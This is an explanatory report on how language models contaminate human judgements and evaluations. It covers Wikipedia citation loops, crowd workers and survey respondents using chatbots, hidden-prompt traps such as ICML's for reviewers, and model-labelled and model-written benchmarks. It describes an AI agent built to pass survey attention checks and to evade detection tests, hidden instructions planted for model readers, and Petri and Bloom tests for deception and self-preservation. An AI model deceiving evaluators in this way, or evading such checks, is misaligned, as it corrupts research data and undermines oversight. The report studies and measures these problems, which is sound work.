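Language models make such loops easier to create because a website can now generate thousands of profiles without a person writing them. Ross told the panel that chatbots also pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles attractive to people who want to promote something. A model may therefore repeat a false claim from Wikipedia to many writers within a short time, any of whom could publish it.

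The French technology news outlet Next has listed about 20,000 French-language news sites that it judges to be largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Wikimédia France and Next planned a clean-up for December 2026, in which volunteers would work through 31 of the sites in 31 days.

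The 30,000 references show how exposed Wikipedia is to generated sites, but only some of them can be part of a loop. A generated site may have taken its information from a real newspaper rather than from Wikipedia. Some references may also be older than the generated text, if a site changed hands after an editor cited it. And the total depends on Next's judgement of which sites are largely machine-written.

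Grokipedia could produce the same problem on a larger scale. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the online encyclopedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, and its chatbot Grok writes and edits the articles. The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025* notes that early reviewers criticised Grokipedia's false statements and its obvious dependence on Wikipedia. When the two encyclopedias agree on a birth year, this may only mean that Grok copied it from Wikipedia. If a website then takes the year from Grokipedia and a Wikipedia editor cites that website, Wikipedia is indirectly citing itself.

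Editors can sometimes detect a loop by comparing dates. Wikipedia's edit history shows when a claim first appeared, and tools such as WikiBlame, which 林 mentions, search the history for the edit that added it. If the claim was on Wikipedia in March and the source in its footnote is from June, the source may have copied it. A source from before March cannot have copied it from that edit. This test requires trustworthy dates, and a generated site can put any date on a page. It also fails if the claim came from a chatbot, since the source's writer may have got the same error from the same model months before the Wikipedia editor did.

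## Measured AI use among people asked for human judgements

People who are asked for labels, survey answers or reviews can get them from a model instead. Unlike researchers who study published text, those who collect these answers can record how people produce them. They can log keystrokes, make copying harder or hide instructions that only a program will read. They then have to infer from what a person did at the keyboard whether a model made the judgement.

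### Summaries from Mechanical Turk

Veselovsky and colleagues made the first such measurement on Amazon Mechanical Turk in June 2023. They paid workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. The task came from a 2019 study of how information gets lost as people pass it on, so it only made sense if people wrote the summaries. But it was easy to do with ChatGPT, which summarises faster than a person and could take the instructions as a prompt. The keyboard log showed that workers often copied the instructions.

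One sign of AI use was a summary's wording. GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own classifier for this task. The training data included 128 human-written summaries from the 2019 study and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. The classifier correctly labelled 99% of the examples held back from training. It gave 21 of the 46 new summaries a probability above 50% of being machine-written, and 15 a probability above 98%, which produces the published range of 33–46%. Because the sample is small, the 95% intervals around these two figures together span 20% to 61%.

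The other signal was pasting, which the classifier did not use. Workers pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but some had only copied phrases from the abstract and shortened them. The researchers therefore measured the longest passage each summary shared with the abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, that passage was less than 10% of the abstract's length, so most of the text had come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of those 13.

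The classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. This is limited evidence that it rarely flags human writing, because a classifier that wrongly flagged a quarter of human summaries would still flag none of five about one time in four. The researchers observed the pasting directly and inferred the use of a model from the wording and the low overlap.

### Asking workers not to use a model

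Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. In early July 2023, 168 people wrote summaries without any instructions about AI, and the researchers estimated that 33–35% had used a model. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the others.

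Later that month they divided 720 people into nine groups. They asked some to summarise the abstract in their own words. They explicitly told others not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and warned that AI use would be monitored. They also made copying harder for some groups, by either showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the classifier's estimate of model use in each group.

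| | No hurdle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct instruction | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining the direct instruction with either hurdle cut estimated AI use by about two fifths. The instruction alone lowered it only from 27.6% to 24.0%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 80 people. But the share of people who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, so the instruction seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use.

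Another check supports this reading. The researchers identified 31 people who had finished implausibly fast or had pasted in the blank lines that ChatGPT's website added to copied text. Only 11 of them admitted using AI, although the researchers had promised that an honest answer would not affect their pay or account.

Estimates of how well prevention works depend heavily on how researchers measure it. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* repeats Prolific's claim that clear reminders can reduce AI-assisted answers by more than 60%. In the 2023 trial, the direct instruction alone reduced model use by about 80% according to self-reports but by only 13% according to the classifier.

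Prevention also had drawbacks. The summaries that the classifier flagged kept more of the abstract's key terms than the others (40% compared with 31%). Among the summaries it classed as human, those by people who had received the direct instruction kept fewer key terms. Disabling copy and paste also removes one of researchers' best signals of AI use.

### Copying and pasting in surveys

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, logged copying and pasting on a survey page with an open-ended question. In this pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied text, pasted text or did both. Some answers clearly came from a model, including one that began "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". Other participants may have copied the question into a translation tool or pasted an answer they had drafted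 elsewhere.

Rilla and colleagues call the 45% a sign of potential model use. Nature's *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?* (2026) goes beyond what the log recorded, describing the figure as an estimate that up to 45% of responses are pasted from a model's output. If 55% of the people who copied or pasted had used a model, as the classifier suggested for copying in the 2023 study, about 25% of all participants would have used one. This estimate is rough because the two tasks differed.

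For their main study, the researchers added two reCAPTCHA checks, which are designed to block automated programs. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 0.2% of participants failed them. This is some evidence that few participants were crude bots, but a person can pass such a check and then ask a chatbot for the answers.

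In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked participants directly, and 34% reported using a model to answer open-ended questions. The true share could be higher, because few of the people caught using a model in the 2023 trial admitted it.

### Agents that complete whole surveys

An AI agent can operate a web browser and complete a survey without a person reading it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one using OpenAI's o4-mini. He gave it a general prompt of about 500 words and, for each run, an invented person's details, such as age, education and income. The agent can select multiple-choice answers and type open-ended ones a key at a time, with typos and corrections, so a log would show no pasting. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant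 to catch careless respondents, and declined 97.7% of tasks meant to expose superhuman abilities, such as quoting the Constitution exactly.

Westwood tested the agent on his own surveys, so his results show what is possible but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that an agent on a commercial panel would also need an account with a believable history and a way past the platform's device checks. The objection is sound, even though one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

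The best evidence on how common AI agents are in online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, 893 respondents from seven online platforms and several AI agents. They chose the five of 12 detection tests that people rarely failed but commercial agents often failed. One test checked for unusually fast or even typing, and two contained hidden instructions telling the respondent to give an unlikely answer. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five.

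| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The researchers inferred the use of agents from failed tests. The failure rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the in-person rate. The tests detected every commercial agent that worked alone, even when the researchers used an improved version of Westwood's prompt. With a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 2.4%, the correction formula for detectors gives an estimated share of agents of about 4% on Prolific and 40% on Mechanical Turk. But the tests detected ChatGPT's Atlas agent only two thirds of the time when a person helped it, and with that sensitivity the Mechanical Turk estimate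 rises to 60%. The Mechanical Turk estimate could also be too high, because people at home can paste text or look up answers, which people in a supervised session are less likely to do.

A study funded by Prolific found far fewer agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The tool had correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by agents and 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the tool. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, suspects that older scripted bots produced the flagged responses, since their answers were poor and chatbots did better than people on the same survey. Although the two studies report different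 levels of automation, both found much more on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific.

An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that evaded every one it attempted. The agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so using it would currently lose money. The tests may also miss people who use a model to improve their own answers. Most of the people counted in the 33% estimated on Prolific in 2023 may have been getting help with their writing, so that estimate is compatible with the 6% there in 2026.

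### Reviewers at machine-learning conferences

Conference reviewers write an assessment of each paper and score it, and developers of automatic reviewing systems can use the scores as labels of quality. Reviewers are usually unpaid. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to nominate a reviewer with each paper they submit, and it may reject all papers by a reviewer who neglects the job. This gives busy authors a reason to produce an acceptable review quickly.

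In 2026 ICML offered reviewers a choice between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. The organisers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that told a model to include two phrases in its review. According to The Slop's *ICML caught LLM-using reviewers with their own medicine*, they picked the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by chance. They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had accepted the ban. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that ICML rejected just under 500 papers as a result.

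The phrases are strong evidence that a model wrote part of the review, but they do not show whether the reviewer or the model chose the score. A reviewer might have judged the paper herself and asked a model to write up her notes. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) claims only that these reviewers used a model at some point. *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* argues that the 51 reviewers flagged in more than half of their reviews had probably outsourced the thinking as well as the writing. That is plausible, but the phrases alone cannot prove it. The 1% also underestimates rule-breaking, because the hidden instructions are easy to circumvent and the total includes reviews for which models were allowed.

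For ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, Pangram classed 21% of reviews (15,899) as fully AI-generated and more than half as involving some AI. It classed none of the human-written reviews in a 2022 control set as fully AI-generated. These figures are not comparable with ICML's, because ICLR allowed reviewers to use models if they disclosed it, whereas ICML counted only people who had agreed not to use them. Pangram inferred AI use from the wording of the reviews, so its figures do not show whether a person or a model chose the scores.

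### When the answer is a single click

Someone who labels a review "positive" or picks the better of two replies writes no text that a detector could examine and has nothing to paste. They can show the item to a chatbot on their phone and select the answer it gives.

A web page can still record some signs of AI use, such as a worker copying the item or answering too quickly to have read it. Researchers can also hide instructions in transparent text that tell a model to choose an unlikely option. When Zhang and colleagues added such a test, the failure rate on Prolific rose from 2.5% to 6.0%. But this test would miss a worker who photographs the screen with a phone, because the photograph would not show the transparent text.

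In Zhang and colleagues' survey, suspected AI responses also changed the results of a question about how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people questioned in person. When the researchers removed responses that had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person average. The removed ratings may still have been sincere, since people who use AI in surveys probably find it more acceptable.

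In other cases no sincere opinion exists. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) notes that an agent can answer questions about a shampoo fluently without ever having used it. A four-star rating from the agent looks the same as one from a customer.

The estimate that about a third of workers used a model for summaries may not apply to labelling. Deciding whether a short review is positive takes a few seconds, so asking a chatbot could take longer than doing the work. A model saves much more time when the worker has to read a long document before choosing a label. Contractors on commercial data-labelling platforms may also have different pay and supervision, so rates from open marketplaces are a poor guide to how often they use models.

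### Pay and agreement checks

Workers paid a fixed amount per item earn more per hour by working faster. Veselovsky and colleagues allowed about four minutes for each $1 summary, which works out to $15 an hour. A worker who used a model to finish in one minute would earn $60 an hour.

Some people fill out surveys as a business. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, who found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. In video interviews, he found that many respondents who looked like bots were people abroad who spoke little English. A chatbot would help such respondents a lot.

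Buyers' quality checks can also reward workers who secretly use AI. A buyer who does not know the right answers may give each item to several workers and treat anyone who often disagrees with the others as careless. Suppose three workers label each item, a third of all workers secretly use the same model, and the model always gives the same answer to the same item. On about 26% of items, at least two of the three workers will have used the model, so its answer becomes the majority label. If that answer is wrong, a worker who labels the item correctly herself will be in the minority, and the buyer may reject her work.

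## Experiments on labels made by models or with model suggestions

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made the best-known case for replacing crowd workers with a chatbot in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*. They gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Mechanical Turk workers the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation and whether its author wanted to repeal Section 230, a US internet law. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd price.

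This study measured accuracy as agreement with political science students the researchers had trained. Three students made the reference labels, two labelled each text, and the comparison included only texts on which both agreed. They agreed on 79% of texts on average, so the comparison left out about a fifth, probably the hardest. On the remaining texts, ChatGPT's accuracy on the yes/no question of whether a text was relevant ranged from 59% to 83% across the four datasets.

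ChatGPT also gave the same label twice for 91% of texts, or 97% at a less random setting, while two crowd workers agreed on 56%. That consistency does not rule out systematic errors.

### A fairer comparison with crowd workers

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, object that studies like this one compare a model with individual workers, whereas experienced buyers collect several labels for each item, drop careless workers during collection and combine the remaining labels. The researchers did all of this on Mechanical Turk, where 415 workers sorted 3,177 sentence fragments from scientific abstracts into five classes, such as "method" and "finding". Each fragment received 20 labels through each of two web interfaces, and the researchers tried eight ways of combining them.

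The best combination of the crowd's labels was 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4 was 83.6% accurate. The gap was far smaller than the 25 points Gilardi and colleagues found, although the task was also different. When the researchers added GPT-4's labels to the crowd's, two of the eight methods of combining labels reached 87.5% and 87.0%, so with either method, keeping the crowd was more accurate than replacing it with GPT-4. The crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other four classes, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

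Newer models label more accurately, but their accuracy still depends on the task. The leading models of 2026 erred on about 8% of Hossain and colleagues' reply pairs, while the models in Kohli's experiment that year disagreed with the human majority on about a third of items.

In some research, people's answers are the subject of study, so a model's answers cannot be more accurate than theirs. *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?* (Ferrazzo, 2025) repeated an experiment in which 34 Spanish–English bilinguals chose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" before an English noun. For objects such as "border", whose Spanish translation ("frontera") has a recognisably feminine ending, people chose the feminine article 55% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 88%. The original study examined how bilinguals speak, so the model's figure is 33 percentage points too high, although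 Ferrazzo writes that the model outperformed the human participants.

### People who check a model's suggestions

Many teams have a model suggest labels and a person approve them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers from Prolific. The main material was 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each excerpt, and a theme became part of the reference if at least three of five workers chose it. A control group worked without help, while other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

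GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on the labels workers chose. In the control group, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority of workers. Among workers who saw the suggestions, 81–87% were, depending on the format. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. The control group found one theme, basing decisions on data, in four excerpts, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. A health department reading the labels from workers who saw the text suggestions would draw a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated than one reading the control group's labels.

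The workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66–79 seconds with GPT-4's. Part of the extra time probably went on an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the experiment does not show that suggestions slow people down. But there was no sign of the time savings that are usually the reason for giving suggestions.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both kinds of reference using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more of the reference labels and adds fewer others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. When the researchers repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1 and its own suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the increase came entirely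 from the change in reference labels.

A reference anchored to one model's suggestions may also favour other models. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against the control group's. Workers who follow GPT-4's suggestions would therefore probably raise Llama's score too, although a different company trained it.

Some of the suggestions may have been correct labels that the control group missed. Looking for 20 themes in a paragraph is hard, and unassisted workers often disagreed with one another. Workers who saw suggestions did no worse on simple comprehension questions. Deliberately wrong suggestions would have shown how often people accept bad advice, but the experiment had none. Even if every change was an improvement, the new reference was no longer independent of the model that had suggested the labels.

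Anchoring also increased agreement between workers. All five agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group, but on 38% when the interface had highlighted those labels in advance. A buyer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would therefore prefer the anchored labels.

Trained assessors may be harder to influence. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of using Umbrela, the toolkit that grades search results with GPT-4o, at TREC 2024. NIST's assessors could see Umbrela's grades while grading passages for 30 search questions, but not for 29 others. For both sets, Umbrela had already removed the passages it had graded irrelevant.

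The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly Umbrela and the assessors ranked the competing search systems. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. On individual questions, tau averaged 0.72 when assessors saw Umbrela's grades and 0.62 when they didn't. That is consistent with anchoring, though the two sets of questions were different and small. The assessors still often overruled Umbrela, raising 75 passages two grades, from "related" to "perfectly relevant", and lowering 182 from "perfectly relevant" to "highly relevant". When the researchers averaged the scores over all questions, tau was almost the same whether assessors saw the grades (0.87) or not (0.89).

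### How labels change research findings

Social scientists often label texts to compare groups, and a small number of errors can change the result. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences each from the Conservative and Labour manifestos, and 300 in each set take a right-wing position on the economy. A model labels every sentence correctly except for 50 Conservative ones, which it wrongly marks as right-wing because they mention the party's name. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but the researcher finds right-wing positions in 35% of Conservative sentences and 30% of Labour ones, a statistically significant difference caused entirely by the labelling errors. The same can happen when the texts are replies from two AI systems and most of a model judge's mistakes favour one of them.

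Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including some of Gilardi and colleagues', and had 18 models label the texts with at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels.

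Their main measure averages two error rates. One is how often model labels produce a significant finding when human labels show none. The other is how often model labels miss or reverse a finding that human labels show. The average was 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. Drawing conclusions at random, with "no difference" half the time, would give about 62%. Missed findings were the most common error, as one would expect if many labelling mistakes affect both groups alike and shrink the measured difference between them.

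Baumann and colleagues arrived at the 31% by counting a change whenever a result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the threshold, and a second set of human labels would probably have changed some of those results too. But the threshold cannot explain why, even when model labels led to a correct finding, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41–77% on average, depending on the size of the model.

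Labelling accuracy was a poor guide to which conclusions would hold. Better models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in the rate of wrong conclusions that the researchers could account for, and prompt wording explained less than 1%. The kind of task mattered more. The rate of wrong conclusions was about 5% for detecting humour and over 65% for some models classifying political ideology. The models included GPT-4o and the largest versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which are now old, and newer models would probably do better.

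A dishonest researcher could try combinations of models and prompts until one gave the desired result. With at least 90 combinations to choose from, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference. They could also hide 98% of the real differences and reverse 68%. Few readers would notice, because each combination looks reasonable by itself. Baumann and colleagues also reviewed 93 papers on labelling with models and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. Forty-eight of those 85 did not discuss checking the model's labels.

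### The dispute over search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about model labels longer and in more detail than most. They want these labels partly because human labelling is expensive. *UMBRELA* (2024), which introduced the toolkit of that name, adds that human assessors may misunderstand what a searcher wanted, so a model may sometimes do better.

The 2024 TREC track gave that argument some support. Assessors usually write the questions themselves, but these came from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, so the assessors had to guess what the searchers meant. One question asked why cancer rates are higher "on the east coast". An assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish descent. Umbrela graded the passage as irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agree with Umbrela.

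Their main result comes from 77 sets of search results submitted by 19 teams. On the 27 questions that assessors labelled without help from a model, Umbrela's ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking, which means the two agreed on the order of about 94% of pairs. The average tau on single questions was only 0.55, but many of the disagreements cancelled out over the whole set. Umbrela also tended to give higher labels than the assessors did, which raises systems' scores but doesn't necessarily change their order. The paper concludes that Umbrela's labels can replace human ones for ranking systems at TREC. Soboroff, a co-author, had argued against model-made relevance labels earlier that year.

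Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, accept the correlation but not the conclusion. They point out that *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which they helped to write, had already found a tau of 0.86 with GPT-3.5 and still advised against replacing people. A high correlation is easy to get when some of the systems are much worse than the rest. Researchers who reuse a benchmark usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and among the top 20 systems tau was only 0.51, which means that Umbrela and the assessors ranked about one pair of systems in four in opposite orders.

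That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best systems had similar scores and 27 questions is a small sample for telling them apart. A second human assessor might also have disagreed with the first just as often, but Upadhyay and colleagues did not have the budget to test this.

An older experiment gives a better reason to worry about the top of the ranking. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues picked documents at random from TREC's pools and treated them as the relevant ones. The best systems scored about as badly as the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained that these random labels reward systems for finding the same documents as other systems. The best systems score badly because they find relevant documents that the others miss. A language model's labels are much better than random ones, but they too penalise a system for finding relevant documents that the model fails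 to label as relevant.

Developers can also design a system to score well on a model's labels. Clarke's team entered a system that used GPT-4o to judge a large pool of documents and ranked them by those judgments. It placed fifth when scored with Umbrela's labels and 28th when scored with the assessors' labels. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* cites a cruder method, in which researchers inserted words from the search query at random places in irrelevant documents. Most of the models they tested then labelled some of those documents relevant.

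### When the search system uses the assessor's model

This problem can arise without cheating, because developers have a good reason to build the assessor into their products. Soboroff argues that deciding whether a document is relevant and retrieving relevant documents are the same task, so anyone who trusts a model as an assessor should use it as the search system. In 2024, models were too slow to search a whole collection this way, but they can easily reorder the first hundred results. When Clarke's team used a model to reorder the results of the track's standard system, that system rose from ninth to fourth place when scored with human labels.

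Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if they all did, in the experiment where Umbrela gave twelve reordered systems near-perfect scores but people did not. The reordering also changed how well Umbrela and the assessors agreed on the ranking, shown as tau in the table.

| Systems compared | As submitted | After reordering with Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
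| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five reordered systems, tau was −0.40, meaning the two rankings agreed on three of ten pairs. The figure is striking but rests on very few comparisons. Most of the disagreement among the top 20 predated the reordering, and the larger change was across the top 60. Some of that change may have come from the systems becoming more alike, which makes any ranking of them less stable. The inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity, because noise cannot raise the scores of twelve systems by a quarter of a point at once.

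The simulation is an extreme case, since the systems used exactly the labels that were later used to score them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* tested a looser connection between systems and labels on TREC data from 2019 and 2020. Its model judges favoured search systems built on language models, and they missed some small differences between systems that were statistically significant on human labels. A preliminary test found no similar preference for documents written by a model.

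In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) had eight re-rankers from three families each label documents as relevant or not. Re-rankers are models that reorder a first list of search results. In about half of the comparisons, using these labels to rank the TREC systems worked as well as using Umbrela's, or better. This supports Soboroff's claim that ranking documents and judging their relevance are the same task.

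Each re-ranker then scored all eight re-rankers and an older keyword-based method. It scored itself highest, other members of its family next and the rest lower. The high score for itself is almost automatic, because a re-ranker sorts documents by its own estimate of relevance and is then graded by the same estimate. The higher scores for its family are not automatic in this way, since re-rankers within a family differ in size and can give different scores. A developer who avoids using the model that grades the test may therefore still benefit from using another model in its family.

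## Experiments on tests written or graded by models

People still wrote the questions in the search experiments, but many newer tests come almost entirely from a model, which writes the questions, supplies the answers and sometimes grades the replies. Perez and colleagues started this line of work in 2022 with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, in which language models wrote questions about how language models behave.

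### How a model-written test is made

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, built a typical model-written test. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers and prompted OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from them into questions, each with one definite answer that takes more than five steps to reach. GPT-4.1 filtered out trivial and duplicate questions. The researchers inspected the remaining 1,690 and rejected 47, leaving 1,643. The answers come from published theorems, so they do not depend on o4-mini's knowledge alone, but the model could have misread a theorem and the researchers could have missed the error.

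Tests of behaviour can't be checked against a published theorem. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) searched for questions that make models treat people differently because of their sex, race or religion. They wrote a few seed questions by hand, and GPT-5 Mini generated more, each in several versions that differ only in who is asking. In one question, a male or female co-founder wants an email proposing how to divide a company's shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed 40% for the co-founder when he was a man and an equal third when she was a woman.

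A target model answers each version three times, and GPT-5 Mini, now acting as judge, scores how biased the difference is (1 to 5). It also scores how relevant the difference is to the question (1 to 5), how openly the answers acknowledge the bias (1 to 5) and whether the bias comes from refusing to answer one version (0 to 1). A formula combines the four scores:

fitness = bias × (1 − relevance/5) × (1 − acknowledgement/5) × (1 − refusal/2).

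A question's fitness can be at most 3.2 (5 × 0.8 × 0.8), and it needs 1.8 to count as good. If the only bias is a refusal, fitness cannot exceed 1.6, so the question fails. GPT-5 Mini rewrites the best questions for the next round, and people check the high-scoring ones before adding them to the benchmark.

This search keeps questions that drew biased answers from a target model, so the benchmark is probably hardest for the models used as targets. Screening by models also partly determined which expert-written questions went into Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 showed the least bias on the finished benchmark, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. Two of those three come from OpenAI, which also made the question writer and judge. The order may well be right, since the judge's scores correlated well with those of 47 human participants, but good agreement on average does not rule out a small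 advantage for OpenAI's models.

### Why researchers want such tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives two reasons for automating this work. Tests take a long time to develop, and they can soon become useless because new models have been trained on them or can pass them easily. Models can also write tests for behaviour that no existing benchmark covers, or for languages with almost no labelled data.

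In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditor model reads an instruction of a few sentences, then plays the user and any software the target model tries to operate. It can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as deceiving the user. One of the 111 published instructions tells the auditor to communicate only in up and down arrows and try to make the target misbehave, a test few people would have built by hand. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested.

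Petri explores many kinds of behaviour, whereas the tool described in *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one at a time. A researcher describes the behaviour, and a model expands the description, invents scenarios, acts them out with the target model and grades the transcripts from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues produced benchmarks for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models. One of the behaviours was self-preservation, and the main public test they list for it consists of a small number of simulated corporate scenarios.

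Nobody knows how often a model really tries to preserve itself, so the judge model's score is the only reference. In the first of two checks on that score, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scores of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human labels (0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). Those two models had an advantage, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes these two made.

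The other check is more independent, because the researchers knew which models they had altered without asking a judge. They instructed Claude models to show ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid the instructions from the judge. Bloom gave clearly higher scores to the altered model than to the unaltered one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, but in the transcripts the unaltered model promoted itself about as often. The differences the researchers created were large, however, and a benchmark often has to rank models that differ only slightly.

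### How much a model gains on its own test

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured the advantage of writing a test for questions with definite answers. Raw scores would not do, because some models write harder tests than others. They therefore divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, and compared the result with the same ratio on a human-made benchmark:

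relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

bias = relative score on the generated test − relative score on the human-made test.

Suppose a model scores 66% on a test it wrote, where the average is 60%, and 50% on a human-made test, where the average is also 50%. Dividing each score by the average gives relative scores of 1.1 and 1.0, so the model's bias is 0.1. Bias on a test the model wrote is called self-bias.

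Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, and all seven took every test. The human-made benchmarks were MATH and MMLU-Pro. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a mathematics test with an average score of 60%, this self-bias would add about six points to the score of the model that wrote the test.

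Yuan and colleagues then looked for the source of the advantage by changing one part of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of human-made questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key to human-made questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Most of the advantage came from the answer key, which contains the author's mistakes. The first three rows add up to more than the fourth, so the effects must overlap. The second row is less certain than the others because Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to reword and answer the generated questions, since hiring people to do them all would have been impractical.

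Some models did worse than expected. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B, for example, had lower relative scores on most of the generated tests than on the human-made ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that contamination inflated its scores on the human-made tests. ConStat, a contamination detection program, supported this, flagging two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

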